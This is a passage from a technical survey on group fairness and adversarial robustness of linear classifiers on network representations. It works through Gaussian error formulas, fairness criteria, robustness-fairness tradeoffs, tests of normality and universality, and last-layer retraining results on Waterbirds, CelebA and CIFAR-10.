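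Steering can equalize the error rates of two populations. Suppose populations A and B are the same size, and both have a 50% base rate and standard deviations of 1, but the class means are 4 apart in A and 2 apart in B. The lowest achievable error rates are 2.3% for A and 15.9% for B. If only B may change, the nearest ideal distribution increases the distance between B's class means to 2.76 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.69, which lowers B's error rate to 2.3%, the same as A's.

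But the best threshold for B hasn't moved from halfway between its class means, so the steered classifier makes the same errors on the original applicants as the old one, 2.3% and 15.9%. Sharma and colleagues bound the equal-opportunity gap on the original data by √(8 × KL divergence), which here allows a gap of up to 85 points. To get the fairness of the steered distribution in practice, the lender would need measurements that separate B's applicants better. Shifting and rescaling the existing scores of everyone in B can't achieve this, because it doesn't change the number of standard deviations between the class means.

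Steering can help more when a shared classifier is badly matched to one population. Sharma and colleagues used steered representations from the language model Llama 2 to predict people's professions from short biographies. Steering reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women for every profession, often by at least as much as earlier steering methods did. All the methods were about 77% to 79% accurate.

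### What the choice of criterion decides

A fairness criterion implies a view about which people have an equal claim to a good outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity from different assumptions about how decisions affect people and which people to compare. Equal false positive rates, for instance, follow from comparing only people whose true class is 0 and assuming that a decision affects them equally whichever population they belong to. In lending, equal opportunity implies that everyone who would repay deserves the same chance of a loan. Statistical parity extends that claim to all applicants, including those who would default and might be worse off with the debt.

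Sarao Mannelli and colleagues mention drug testing as a setting where statistical parity may not make sense. If a drug works for more women than men, parity would mean withholding it from women who would benefit or giving it to men who would not.

The formulas also do not determine how to weigh mistakes against each other. In the example based on Kini and colleagues' model, someone has to decide whether preventing 28 mistakes in a small population justifies 119 more in a large one. The answer might depend on whether a mistake means a mislabelled photograph or an untreated illness, and on whether the small population is already disadvantaged in other ways. Individuals can also have competing claims. With the thresholds that give statistical parity in the lending example, an applicant from B with a score of −0.5 gets a loan, but an applicant from A with the same score does not.

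Every criterion here except statistical parity relies on the recorded class being correct. If a bank gave some people worse terms and they defaulted as a result, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds on the bank's records and still reproduce that unfairness. Statistical parity does not use the class labels, so errors in them cannot distort the measurement, but it also ignores any real difference between groups in who would repay.

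## Adversarial perturbations and unequal group errors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier fail, such as a shift in pixel values too slight for a person to notice. Worst-group error measures robustness to a different kind of change, in which the groups become more or less common but the images stay the same. Training for one kind of robustness can reduce the other.

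### The error under attack

Suppose an attacker can add any vector of length at most ε to x, which is called an ℓ2 attack. The most harmful choice points straight at the decision boundary and changes the score w·x + b by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. If Σ is the identity matrix, the score's standard deviation is also ‖w‖₂. The attack therefore has the same effect as moving every group's mean ε standard deviations closer to the boundary, and a group at distance d has error

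Φ(−(d − ε))

For two groups at distances of 2 and 1 from the decision boundary, a perturbation of ε = 0.5 raises the first group's error from 2.3% to 6.7% and the second's from 15.9% to 30.9%. The weaker group's error rises by 15 percentage points and the stronger group's by only 4.4, because the boundary is closer to the peak of the weaker group's bell curve, so the same shift pushes more of that group across it. The relative increase is larger for the stronger group, whose error almost triples while the weaker group's almost doubles.

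For other attacks and covariances, the shift is ε‖w‖\*/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations. ‖w‖\* is the length of w for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every coordinate by up to ε. With 2,048 equal weights and Σ equal to the identity, changing each coordinate by only 0.01 moves every mean by 0.45 standard deviations.

The sum of the absolute weights also explains why robust classifiers need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes with means ±θ of length √d and noise σ in each coordinate, where σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4). Using one labelled example as the weight vector is enough for a 1% error. But those weights contain noise in every coordinate, so their absolute values add up to roughly 0.8dσ. The mean score is about d, and an ℓ∞ attack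 of size ε can lower it by roughly 0.8εdσ. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so n has to grow in proportion to ε²√d to offset the attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce this number of examples by more than a factor of about log d.

The ε in these formulas is the size of the change in the representation produced by a network's frozen layers. In practice, attackers change pixels, and those layers can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the representation.

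### The most accurate, fairest and most robust thresholds

When Σ is the identity, an ℓ2 attack reduces every group's margin by the same amount under every linear classifier. The classifier with the lowest worst-group error therefore also has the lowest worst-group error under attack. Robustness and fairness can conflict when the groups have different variances or when training minimises the average error.

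Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, combine both conditions in a one-dimensional model. Two equally common classes have means m apart. The narrow class has standard deviation 1 and the wide class has standard deviation K > 1. The classes are also the protected groups, so fairness here means equal class errors. Measured from the narrow class's mean, the three thresholds are

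- fairest: m / (K + 1)
- most accurate: [−m + K√(m² + 2(K² − 1) ln K)] / (K² − 1)
- most robust: [−m + (K² + 1)ε + K√((m − 2ε)² + 2(K² − 1) ln K)] / (K² − 1)

"Most robust" means the lowest average error under attack. For m = 3, K = 2 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give the first three rows below. The last row is for the threshold that equalises the two errors under attack.

| Threshold | Narrow class | Wide class | Narrow, attacked | Wide, attacked | Average, attacked |
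|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest, 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
| Most accurate, 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Most robust, 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| Equal errors under attack, 1.17 | 12.2% | 18.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |

At the fairest threshold, each class's mean is one of its own standard deviations away, but the narrow class is twice as dense there because its standard deviation is half as large, so moving the threshold towards the wide class corrects more mistakes than it causes. An attack makes this move more beneficial because it brings both means half a unit closer to the threshold, which is half a standard deviation for the narrow class but only a quarter for the wide one. The most robust threshold therefore lies even further from the narrow class.

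Tran and colleagues explain the conflict through the distance between the data and the decision threshold. When two equally common classes have equal error rates, half of all the data falls on each side of the threshold, so the fairest threshold is the median of the pooled data. The median minimizes the average distance to the data, so the fairest classifier is the easiest to attack by this measure.

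Their theorem puts the thresholds in this order only up to a limit on K, which is 5 in this example. (One of their own illustrations, with K = 10 and means 2 apart, is outside the limit.)

The conflict also depends on measuring robustness by average error. The "most robust" threshold has the highest worst-class error under attack in the table, at 35.2%, compared with 30.9% for the fairest one. Someone who wanted to minimize worst-class error under attack would choose a threshold of 1.17, which is much closer to the fairest threshold than to the most robust one. So the model shows a conflict between equal errors on clean data and low *average* error under attack, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

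### A small average cost can hide a large group cost

Several results suggest that a classifier can be made robust without losing much accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, proved that for two balanced Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the best robust classifier loses clean accuracy at most in proportion to ε². Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and allowed boundaries of any shape. They proved that the robust boundary stays within a distance of order ε or √ε of the most accurate boundary, depending on how smooth that boundary is.

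However, more data does not always eliminate the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in one special case, a simplified language-model architecture loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy after adversarial training, even with unlimited data.

These statements concern average accuracy or the position of the boundary, but group errors are more sensitive to small shifts in the threshold. Moving the threshold by an amount of order ε from its most accurate position changes the average error only by order ε², because the average error is flat around its minimum. The same shift changes the two class errors by order ε, in opposite directions. In the example above, switching from the most accurate to the most robust threshold raises the average clean error by 0.6 points and the wide class's error by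 4.9 points. Halving ε reduces these increases to 0.14 and 2.2 points.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Adversarial training perturbs the training examples to increase the current classifier's loss, then trains the classifier to minimise its loss on the perturbed examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training affected the ten classes of CIFAR-10 very unequally, even though the classes are the same size.

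| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under the same attack, the standard network misclassified every image in both classes, so adversarial training helped cats too, though far less than it helped cars. Xu and colleagues explained the pattern with a higher-dimensional version of the unequal-variance model, in which adversarial training moves the boundary towards the wider class. In their model, this lowers the clean error for the easier class, as in the threshold table, but on CIFAR-10 the clean error rose for both cars and cats.

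Tran and colleagues tested the reverse effect, of fairness on robustness, by adding a fairness penalty to ordinary training. On a dataset of faces labelled by ethnicity, fairer networks had up to 9% more boundary errors, meaning correct predictions that a small perturbation reverses. A bounded loss, which stops badly misclassified examples from dominating training, reduced the problem. The penalty also raised the error on unperturbed images, so some of the vulnerability may come from the networks being less accurate overall. The experiments estimated distance to the decision boundary from the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities, which is only a rough substitute.

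### Which conclusions need unequal variances

If K = 1 and the classes are equally common, all three thresholds lie at the midpoint and the conflict disappears. In balanced data, the threshold therefore shifts only when the variances are unequal. A weaker group can still have a larger loss under attack when the variances are equal, because this requires only that the group starts closer to the boundary.

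With imbalanced classes, the threshold moves even when the variances are equal. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved that, in this model, the classifier with the lowest average error under an ℓ2 attack, among all classifiers, is the one that would be best without an attack if the means were ε closer to the centre. In one of their examples, the means are ±1, the standard deviation is 1, ε is 0.5 and the rare class has 20% of the data. The best threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39, which is beyond the rare class's mean. The clean error on the rare class rises from 38% to 65%, while the clean error on the common class falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. A threshold of 0 would give both classes a clean error of 15.9%, but its average error under attack is 30.9%, compared with 18.6% for the best threshold.

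Variance may also be the wrong explanation for the unequal class errors on CIFAR-10. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a class's accuracy under attack had no clear relation to its variance but a strong relation to its average distance from the other classes. With the same cat images, cats were the hardest class when the other four classes were animals and the easiest when the other four were not. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also attributes the unequal errors to unequal distances between classes, and to averaging the loss over all examples. The distance explanation fits the calculation with distances of 2 and 1 better than it fits the unequal-variance model.

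The remedy depends on the explanation. If the hard class is too wide, it makes sense to hold back the easy classes. Lee and colleagues instead adjust the loss weights and perturbation sizes mainly between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and report that this improves worst-class accuracy under attack without lowering the average. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many other training methods for the same problem and adds a way to measure the disparity in networks that are already trained.

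### Adversarial training and spurious correlations

Adversarial training can also change how much a classifier relies on the attribute. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an early, extreme example. In its model, one feature equals the class label (±1) 95% of the time. The many other features are Gaussian and only weakly predictive individually, but together they predict the class with over 99% accuracy. An ℓ∞ attack can reverse all the weak signals while barely changing the strong feature. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

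That classifier has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. But if we treat the strong feature as an attribute, it misclassifies the 5% of examples whose attribute and class disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Unequal variances do not cause this failure.

The four-group model shows a milder version. Let the class and the background each have their own coordinate, with means ±2 and noise of standard deviation 1, and choose the linear classifier with the lowest average error under attack. Its clean error on the minority groups is:

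| Share with matching background | No attack in training | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 6.6% | 8.7% | 7.1% |

The examples at the boundary determine the best classifier. An ℓ2 attack moves every group closer to the boundary, which multiplies the density of majority examples there, relative to minority ones, by exp(ε(d_maj − d_min)), where d_maj and d_min are the groups' distances from the boundary. This gives the majority more influence, so the classifier relies more on the background. With balanced groups, the best classifier ignores the background and the two distances are equal, so the attack doesn't change the classifier.

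An ℓ∞ attack penalizes a classifier for using a second coordinate, because the attacker can change both coordinates at once. This penalty outweighs the majority's extra influence when the correlation is moderate. The classifier ignores the background completely when the matching share is below 62.5%.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found the same pattern more generally in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They fit a classifier, perturbed the data against it and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. ℓ∞ perturbations often improved accuracy on balanced test data when the correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong if the class was easier to detect than the attribute. If the correlation was strong and the attribute was easier to detect, both kinds of perturbation reduced accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results, but all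 the tests used synthetic Gaussian data.

The best evidence from real images comes from Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They refit only the last layer of 20 adversarially trained networks on Waterbirds. All ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than standard networks did. The networks also lost more accuracy than expected on photographs of household objects in unusual settings, but not on images with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. Because the refitting used the imbalanced Waterbirds training set, these results do not show whether group balancing would remove the extra reliance on backgrounds, as it does in the Gaussian model.

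## How closely network representations match the Gaussian model

The error formulas assume that each group's representations are Gaussian and stay fixed while the classifier changes. Real representations are not exactly Gaussian, but the formulas can still work as long as the score w·x + b is close to Gaussian within each group. Last-layer retraining keeps the representations fixed, while interventions that train the whole network change them.

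### Tests of normality

ResNet-50's representations can't be exactly Gaussian, because each of the 2,048 coordinates is an average of activations that are never negative, and a Gaussian variable always has some chance of being negative. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) reports that the features of Inception-v3, another image network, fail normality tests on individual coordinates. One non-Gaussian coordinate is enough to show that the whole vector isn't Gaussian, but a vector can also be non-Gaussian when every coordinate is Gaussian.

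A linear classifier uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, so testing such sums is more informative. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) tests sums with random weights. Inception's features again looked non-Gaussian, while those of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, came closer. Neither result is strong evidence against the group-Gaussian model, because both tests covered whole image collections, and a mixture of groups would fail them even if every group were exactly Gaussian.

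Tests within a class are more relevant. *Igeood* (2022) tests each coordinate separately for each class in a DenseNet, another image network. It finds that the coordinates of most hidden layers look Gaussian, but those of the penultimate layer, whose output last-layer retraining uses, sometimes don't. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence. It fits a Gaussian to each coordinate for each class of ImageNet and uses the fit to recognise images from classes absent from the training data. This beat earlier methods on several networks, so the Gaussians describe the classes well enough to be useful.

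This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. A rough fit may be enough to recognise unfamiliar images. Both papers treat the coordinates one at a time, so they don't show how the coordinates vary together. Rabinowitz and colleagues also fit their Gaussians only to correctly classified images, which leaves out the misclassified images that determine the error rate.

The training method also affects how Gaussian the representations are. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) compares standard batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features, with a version that also makes their distribution more Gaussian. In a ResNet-34, the second version produced more Gaussian features throughout the network. Some losses may have a similar effect without a special layer. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) describes a result by Betser and colleagues about a contrastive loss, which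 pulls together the representations of two versions of an image and pushes different images apart. Under certain assumptions, low-dimensional projections of these representations become Gaussian as the dimension of the representations grows. The result covers all images together, so it doesn't imply that each group is Gaussian.

### Tails and covariances

The lengths of feature vectors can reveal departures from the Gaussian model that tests of single coordinates can miss. In 2,048 dimensions, a vector of independent standard Gaussians has a length of about 45, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lengths of real representations can vary much more. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares the lengths of real feature vectors with those of vectors drawn from Gaussians with the same class means and a shared covariance. The real lengths had heavy tails in SwinV2-B but roughly matched the Gaussian model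 in ViT-augreg. Both networks are image transformers, so the Gaussian assumption can be reasonable for one model and poor for a similar one.

One possible cause is that some images produce stronger activations everywhere, which multiplies the whole vector by a common factor. Adding more coordinates doesn't average this factor out. Suppose the noise in a group's scores has a standard deviation of 0.45 for half the images and 1.34 for the other half, so the overall standard deviation is 1. The table compares the resulting error with the Gaussian formula.

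| Distance from group mean to boundary | Gaussian formula | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 12.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.63% |

The formula is fairly accurate for groups with high error but poor for groups with very low error. Worst-group error is usually high enough for the formula to be fairly accurate. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that when the data are separable, the tails also affect where training puts the boundary.

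There is less evidence on whether groups share a covariance. Rabinowitz and colleagues give each class its own variances, because a coordinate can vary a lot in one class and very little in another. A full comparison is impossible for the groups in Waterbirds, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million distinct entries and the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. But the error formula requires only the standard deviation of each group's scores, which 56 new images would estimate to within about 10%. Giving each group its own standard deviation and comparing the formula's predictions with the observed errors would be a more useful check than a normality test.

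### How many directions the data use

Representations also vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Stromberg and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks, whose representations have 512 coordinates. Three directions captured 99% of the variance for a CelebA model that detected straight hair, and two did for a CIFAR-10 model that distinguished planes from trucks.

Counting only the effective dimensions changes the dimension ratio δ, and with it the recommended class weight. In CelebA, 21% of the photographs show straight hair. With 1,000 retraining images and all 512 coordinates, δ is 0.51, and the formula of Stromberg and colleagues gives no weight that equalises the class errors. With three effective dimensions, δ is 0.003 and the formula gives 3.78, almost the same as the usual inverse-frequency weight of 3.76. The correction to the usual weight matters only when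 images are very scarce, as with 20 images, where the recommended weight is 5.3.

Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that their way of counting dimensions is heuristic. It also has a problem in principle, because squared loss without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible change of coordinates. Fitting a low-variance direction then takes as much data as fitting a high-variance one, so all 512 dimensions count. A small effective dimension makes sense only if something discourages the classifier from using low-variance directions, such as a penalty on large weights or a limited number of training steps.

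Ridge regression, which adds the penalty λ‖w‖² to the average squared loss, has a standard formula for this. A direction with variance v counts as

v / (v + λ)

of a dimension. Suppose three directions each have variance 0.33 and the other 509 share the remaining 0.01 equally. With no penalty the effective dimension is 512, with λ = 0.001 it is about 13, and with λ = 0.01 it is about 4. So the effective dimension depends on the training method as well as on the data, and the 99% rule takes no account of the method.

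Variance is also a poor measure of how useful a direction is for classification, because a small gap between class means still helps if the noise in that direction is even smaller. The directions that account for the last 1% of the variance could in principle contain most of the information about the class.

### Neural collapse

If a network continues training long after it fits its training data, the representations of each class can shrink towards a single point, the class mean. Researchers call this neural collapse. Hill and colleagues measure it with

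NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_within is the covariance within classes, Σ_between is the covariance of the class means, and the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one. Complete collapse gives NC₁ = 0.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to 2σ²/D², where D is the Euclidean distance between the class means and σ is the standard deviation within classes along the line joining them. Class means four standard deviations apart give NC₁ = 0.125. If the scores along that line were Gaussian, the error on each class would be 2.3%.

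Complete collapse would make the Gaussian model useless for the training images. All waterbirds would have the same representation whatever their background, so Σ and the attribute gap Δa would both be zero. Reweighting groups could not then correct for the background, because the training vectors would contain no information about it. New images do not collapse completely, so a network could still make background-related errors on them. This would be a reason to retrain the last layer on held-out images, and Hill and colleagues initially expected it to explain why last-layer retraining works.

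Their measurements did not support that explanation. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, NC₁ fell during the first few passes through the data, then stayed roughly constant and still wasn't approaching zero after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The values for training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. It is therefore reasonable to model the groups in these benchmarks as clouds with some spread.

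For the two image datasets, Hill and colleagues measured vectors with 100,352 coordinates. This equals ResNet-50's 2,048 features at each of 49 image positions, which suggests that they measured the features before the network averages them into the last layer's input. Their evidence about that input is therefore a little indirect. The averaging could remove some of the variation within classes, so the last layer may receive more tightly clustered vectors than these measurements indicate.

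### When only means and covariances matter

The central limit theorem explains how a score can be nearly Gaussian when the vector is not. A sum of many independent contributions is close to Gaussian if none of them dominates. If a classifier gives equal weight to 100 independent coordinates with the same variance, the shape of each coordinate's distribution hardly affects the score, but if a single coordinate accounts for 90% of the score's variance, the score's distribution has nearly the same shape as that coordinate's. How close the score is to Gaussian therefore depends on the weights, and training gives the largest weights to the coordinates that separate the classes.

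Universality theorems make this idea precise by giving conditions under which a classifier has the same error as it would on Gaussian data with matching means and covariances, in the limit where the dimension and the number of examples are both large. Goldt and colleagues (2021), among others, proved such results for random features, which pass the input through a fixed layer of random weights. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) extends these results to mixtures, including images from generative networks. This version is closest to the group-Gaussian model because it replaces each component of the data with its own Gaussian.

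Images from generative networks are a natural test case because these networks transform Gaussian noise into pictures. If a small change in the noise never causes a very large change in the picture, averages over many coordinates stay predictable. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) use an assumption of this kind in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. They credit Seddik and colleagues (2020) with showing how much realistic data it covers, though photographs may or may not satisfy it.

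Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, used the replica method to derive two main conditions under which a single Gaussian can replace a whole mixture. All clusters must have the same covariance, and the labels must be uncorrelated with the positions of the clusters. They tested the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with labels from a random linear rule. After a random feature layer, the predictions matched both training and test errors. On raw CIFAR-10 images, the predictions matched the training error of ridge regression but not the test error, a mismatch they attribute to unequal covariances.

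Those random labels were unrelated to what the images showed. In Waterbirds, the class determines which clusters an image can belong to, so the second condition fails and a single Gaussian is not enough. Pesce and colleagues also found that even a small correlation between labels and cluster positions can make the single-Gaussian prediction wrong.

A Gaussian model can also predict the average error closely while missing large differences between groups. In the two-coordinate example from Garg and colleagues, the classifier with weights (1, 2) had an average error of 5.8%. Replacing each class with one Gaussian of the same mean and covariance predicts 5.2%, but this approximation does not show that the error is 1.3% on the majority groups and 91% on the minority groups. A universality theorem therefore supports the group formulas only if it holds within each group.

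### Where universality fails

Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, model each example as a sum of independent factors. A few informative factors have means that depend on the class, and the rest are noise. The noise factors can have almost any distribution without affecting the classification error in high dimensions, but the error matches that of a Gaussian mixture only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class.

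A classifier's error can depend on the shape of the noise even when the class means and variances stay the same. Suppose there is one informative factor, with mean +√2 or −√2 depending on the class and variance 1, and the classifier uses a threshold of zero. If the noise is Gaussian, the error is Φ(−√2) ≈ 7.9%. If the noise is uniform, the error is about 9.2%. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the error is zero, because the positive class only takes the values 2.41 and 0.41 and the negative class only takes −2.41 and −0.41.

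Squared loss is a partial exception. Mai and Liao prove that a classifier trained with it is as accurate on real data as one trained on the matching Gaussian data, even when the informative factors are not Gaussian. The result compares both classifiers on real data, so it doesn't guarantee that Φ gives the right error. The Gaussian model's squared-loss weights are therefore more trustworthy than the error rates calculated from them. Logistic loss can adapt to the shape of the informative factors and sometimes does better, so a ranking of interventions under squared loss may not hold under logistic loss.

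Mai and Liao's theorem also assumes that the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction, which conflicts with the measurements above. If two or three directions contain 99% of the variance, there may be too little averaging for the theorem to be reliable.

Yaakoubi and colleagues separate the two sources of randomness in a test score. For a new example x, the score behaves like

μ\*·x + α\*z

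where μ\* is the average weight vector over possible training sets, z is a standard Gaussian variable, and α\* measures how much the fitted weights vary between training sets. The second term is always Gaussian, so the score is Gaussian exactly when μ\*·x is. When data are scarce, α\* is large and can hide an irregular shape in the first term. With more data it shrinks, and the shape of the representations becomes more important. The formulas for unlimited data therefore rely most on the groups being Gaussian.

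This result depends partly on a conjecture that extends the convex Gaussian minimax theorem to other distributions, but it agreed with the simulations. On MNIST digits, the scores were visibly non-Gaussian, and predictions that assumed Gaussian scores did not match the observed error.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that random features can also violate universality. The Gaussian prediction works when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion to the input dimension. It can fail when they grow with the square of that dimension and the label depends on only a few directions of the input. The failure doesn't appear when squared loss is used for both training and testing, but it does when test error is measured by counting misclassified examples.

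Their repair keeps the few informative directions as they are and treats everything else as Gaussian. The group-Gaussian model does something similar by separating the data by class and attribute, but it misses any other structure within a group. Suppose a tenth of a group is an unusual species whose mean score is one standard deviation on the wrong side of the boundary, while the rest average three standard deviations on the right side. The group's error is 8.5%, but a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance predicts 4.8%. Neither figure shows that the error on the unusual species is 84%.

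### What a fixed representation leaves out

The Gaussian model takes the class gap, the attribute gap and the covariance as given, so it cannot predict which features a network will learn. This is a large omission because the features limit how far reweighting can reduce the error. If the class means are four Mahalanobis units apart and the gaps are orthogonal, no choice of group weights can reduce the worst-group error below 2.3%. A network whose features increased the distance to five could reach 0.6%.

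Learning features can also make the Gaussian approximation worse. Pesce and colleagues cite a result by Ba and colleagues (2022) that when a network starts with random features and then trains them, universality holds after a few training steps but fails after many. This fits Mai and Liao's theory, because training aligns the features with the directions that predict the label, which are the directions along which the distribution's shape matters. But earlier simulations found that Gaussian formulas worked well for some fully trained networks, so the failure need not be large in practice.

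Some interventions are designed to change the representations. The training penalty in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* depends on the group means, so its gradients also reach the earlier layers and can shrink the attribute gap and widen the class gap. The group-Gaussian formula can describe the network before and after this training, but it can't predict how much the gaps will change or whether the covariance will change too.

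Ordinary balancing can also behave differently when all layers train. Hill and colleagues compared three ways of balancing the classes: discarding examples, sampling rare classes more often and upweighting rare classes. In theory, all three have the same optimum with unlimited data. In full training, however, the wrong choice could greatly reduce worst-group accuracy, and which choice was wrong depended on the dataset. On CelebA, full training with upweighting did very badly, but refitting only the last layer on class-balanced data restored worst-group accuracy to about the level of the best fully trained network. The earlier layers had evidently kept the necessary information. Hill and colleagues attribute the poor results to the dynamics of full training, which a model of fixed representations does not include.

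Restricting the model to linear rules can hide much larger differences. Suppose one class has group means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No line puts all four means on the correct side, so every linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least 50%, however the groups are weighted. But if the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation 0.5, the sign of the product x₁x₂ gives the right class about 96% of the time in every group. A network with another trainable layer could learn this product as a feature, and its last layer could then separate the classes with a threshold.

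## Testing the predictions on image and text datasets

Real representations match the Gaussian model only roughly, so the model's predictions need testing. Researchers usually do this in two steps. They first draw synthetic data from the model, train classifiers on it, and compare their errors with those the formulas predict. Then they retrain the last layer of a real network and check whether the same conclusions hold.

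The simulation can check the algebra but not the assumptions, because the synthetic data satisfy them by construction. Welfert and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from their two-dimensional model at a range of minority shares. Upweighting, downsampling and mixup had a low worst-group error even when the minority was tiny, and the error of standard training fell to the same level at full balance, as their theorem predicts. But at a minority share of 1/64, downsampling those 10,000 examples leaves about 625, which is plenty in two dimensions. Downsampling CelebA's validation photographs leaves 728 in 2,048 dimensions, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much discarding data hurts accuracy there.

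On real data, a prediction can be right about the direction of an effect, the ranking of several methods, or the error rate. The direction is the easiest to get right, since almost any account of group imbalance predicts that balancing helps the minority. Rankings are more informative, but the model mainly predicts a tie between balancing and mixup, and experimental noise can easily make two methods look tied. The error rate is the hardest to predict, because heavy tails, unequal covariances or overlapping gaps could each make the prediction wrong.

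### Comparing the interventions

Welfert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of three datasets and retrained its last layer on the validation images. They used logistic loss with a strong ℓ1 penalty instead of squared loss. Their proof that upweighting and downsampling have the same optimum still applies to this loss, but their proof that mixup matches them does not. The table shows worst-group error, averaged over ten runs.

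| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 19.3% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Upweighting | 21.7% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Mixup | 22.9% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Standard training | 56.7% | 14.5% | 9.1% |

The predicted direction is right on all three datasets. The predicted tie between the three interventions is harder to judge. On CelebA they differ by up to 3.6 points, but the test set has only 180 blond men, so an error rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3 points. Downsampling also varied by 3.1 points between runs. Upweighting didn't vary, because it is deterministic and every run used the same network and images. The reported spread therefore leaves out the variation between networks. On Colored MNIST, downsampling was 1.6 points worse than upweighting, with a spread of only 0.4. This fits the limited-data theory, in which downsampling does worse because it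 discards examples.

Waterbirds is a weaker test than it looks, because its validation images are already balanced between backgrounds, so the interventions have no spurious correlation to remove. Welfert and colleagues describe these images as balanced by class too, but Hill and colleagues report 933 landbirds and 266 waterbirds. Under the model, the 4.6-point gap between standard training and balancing must therefore come from class imbalance. It is puzzling, then, that mixup matches balancing, since mixup as the paper defines it keeps the class proportions and should correct only part of the problem. The match would make sense if the experiment drew equal numbers of blends from both classes.

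Chaudhuri and colleagues compared standard training with a last layer refitted on downsampled data. With all 2,048 coordinates, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA, similar to the results in their four-dimensional version. Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds but fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. These results support the predicted direction and suggest that a model with very few dimensions can capture most of the effect. Including upweighting would have helped test their explanation based on tails, because upweighting should do nothing for a maximum-margin classifier but should match downsampling if data are plentiful.

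Most of these experiments have two classes and two attribute values, giving four groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) redraws photographs in different visual styles to create 12 datasets, each with 20 classes and 20 styles, for a total of 4,800 groups. Simple balancing remained competitive, but the ranking of methods changed as the number of groups grew, so a ranking found with four groups may not hold for 400.

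### Testing the corrected class weight

The limited-data theory predicts that as retraining data become scarce, the best weight on the minority class rises above the usual inverse-frequency weight, and it gives a formula for the increase. Stromberg and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a ResNet-34, then refitting its last layer with squared loss at many values of the minority-class weight. They repeated each refit on ten random subsets of the held-out images.

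They set the number of dimensions in the formula to the effective dimension, which is the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance. The table gives the formula's values for their CIFAR-10 tasks.

| Task | Images | Effective dimension | Inverse-frequency weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes (9%) and trucks | 90 | 2 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
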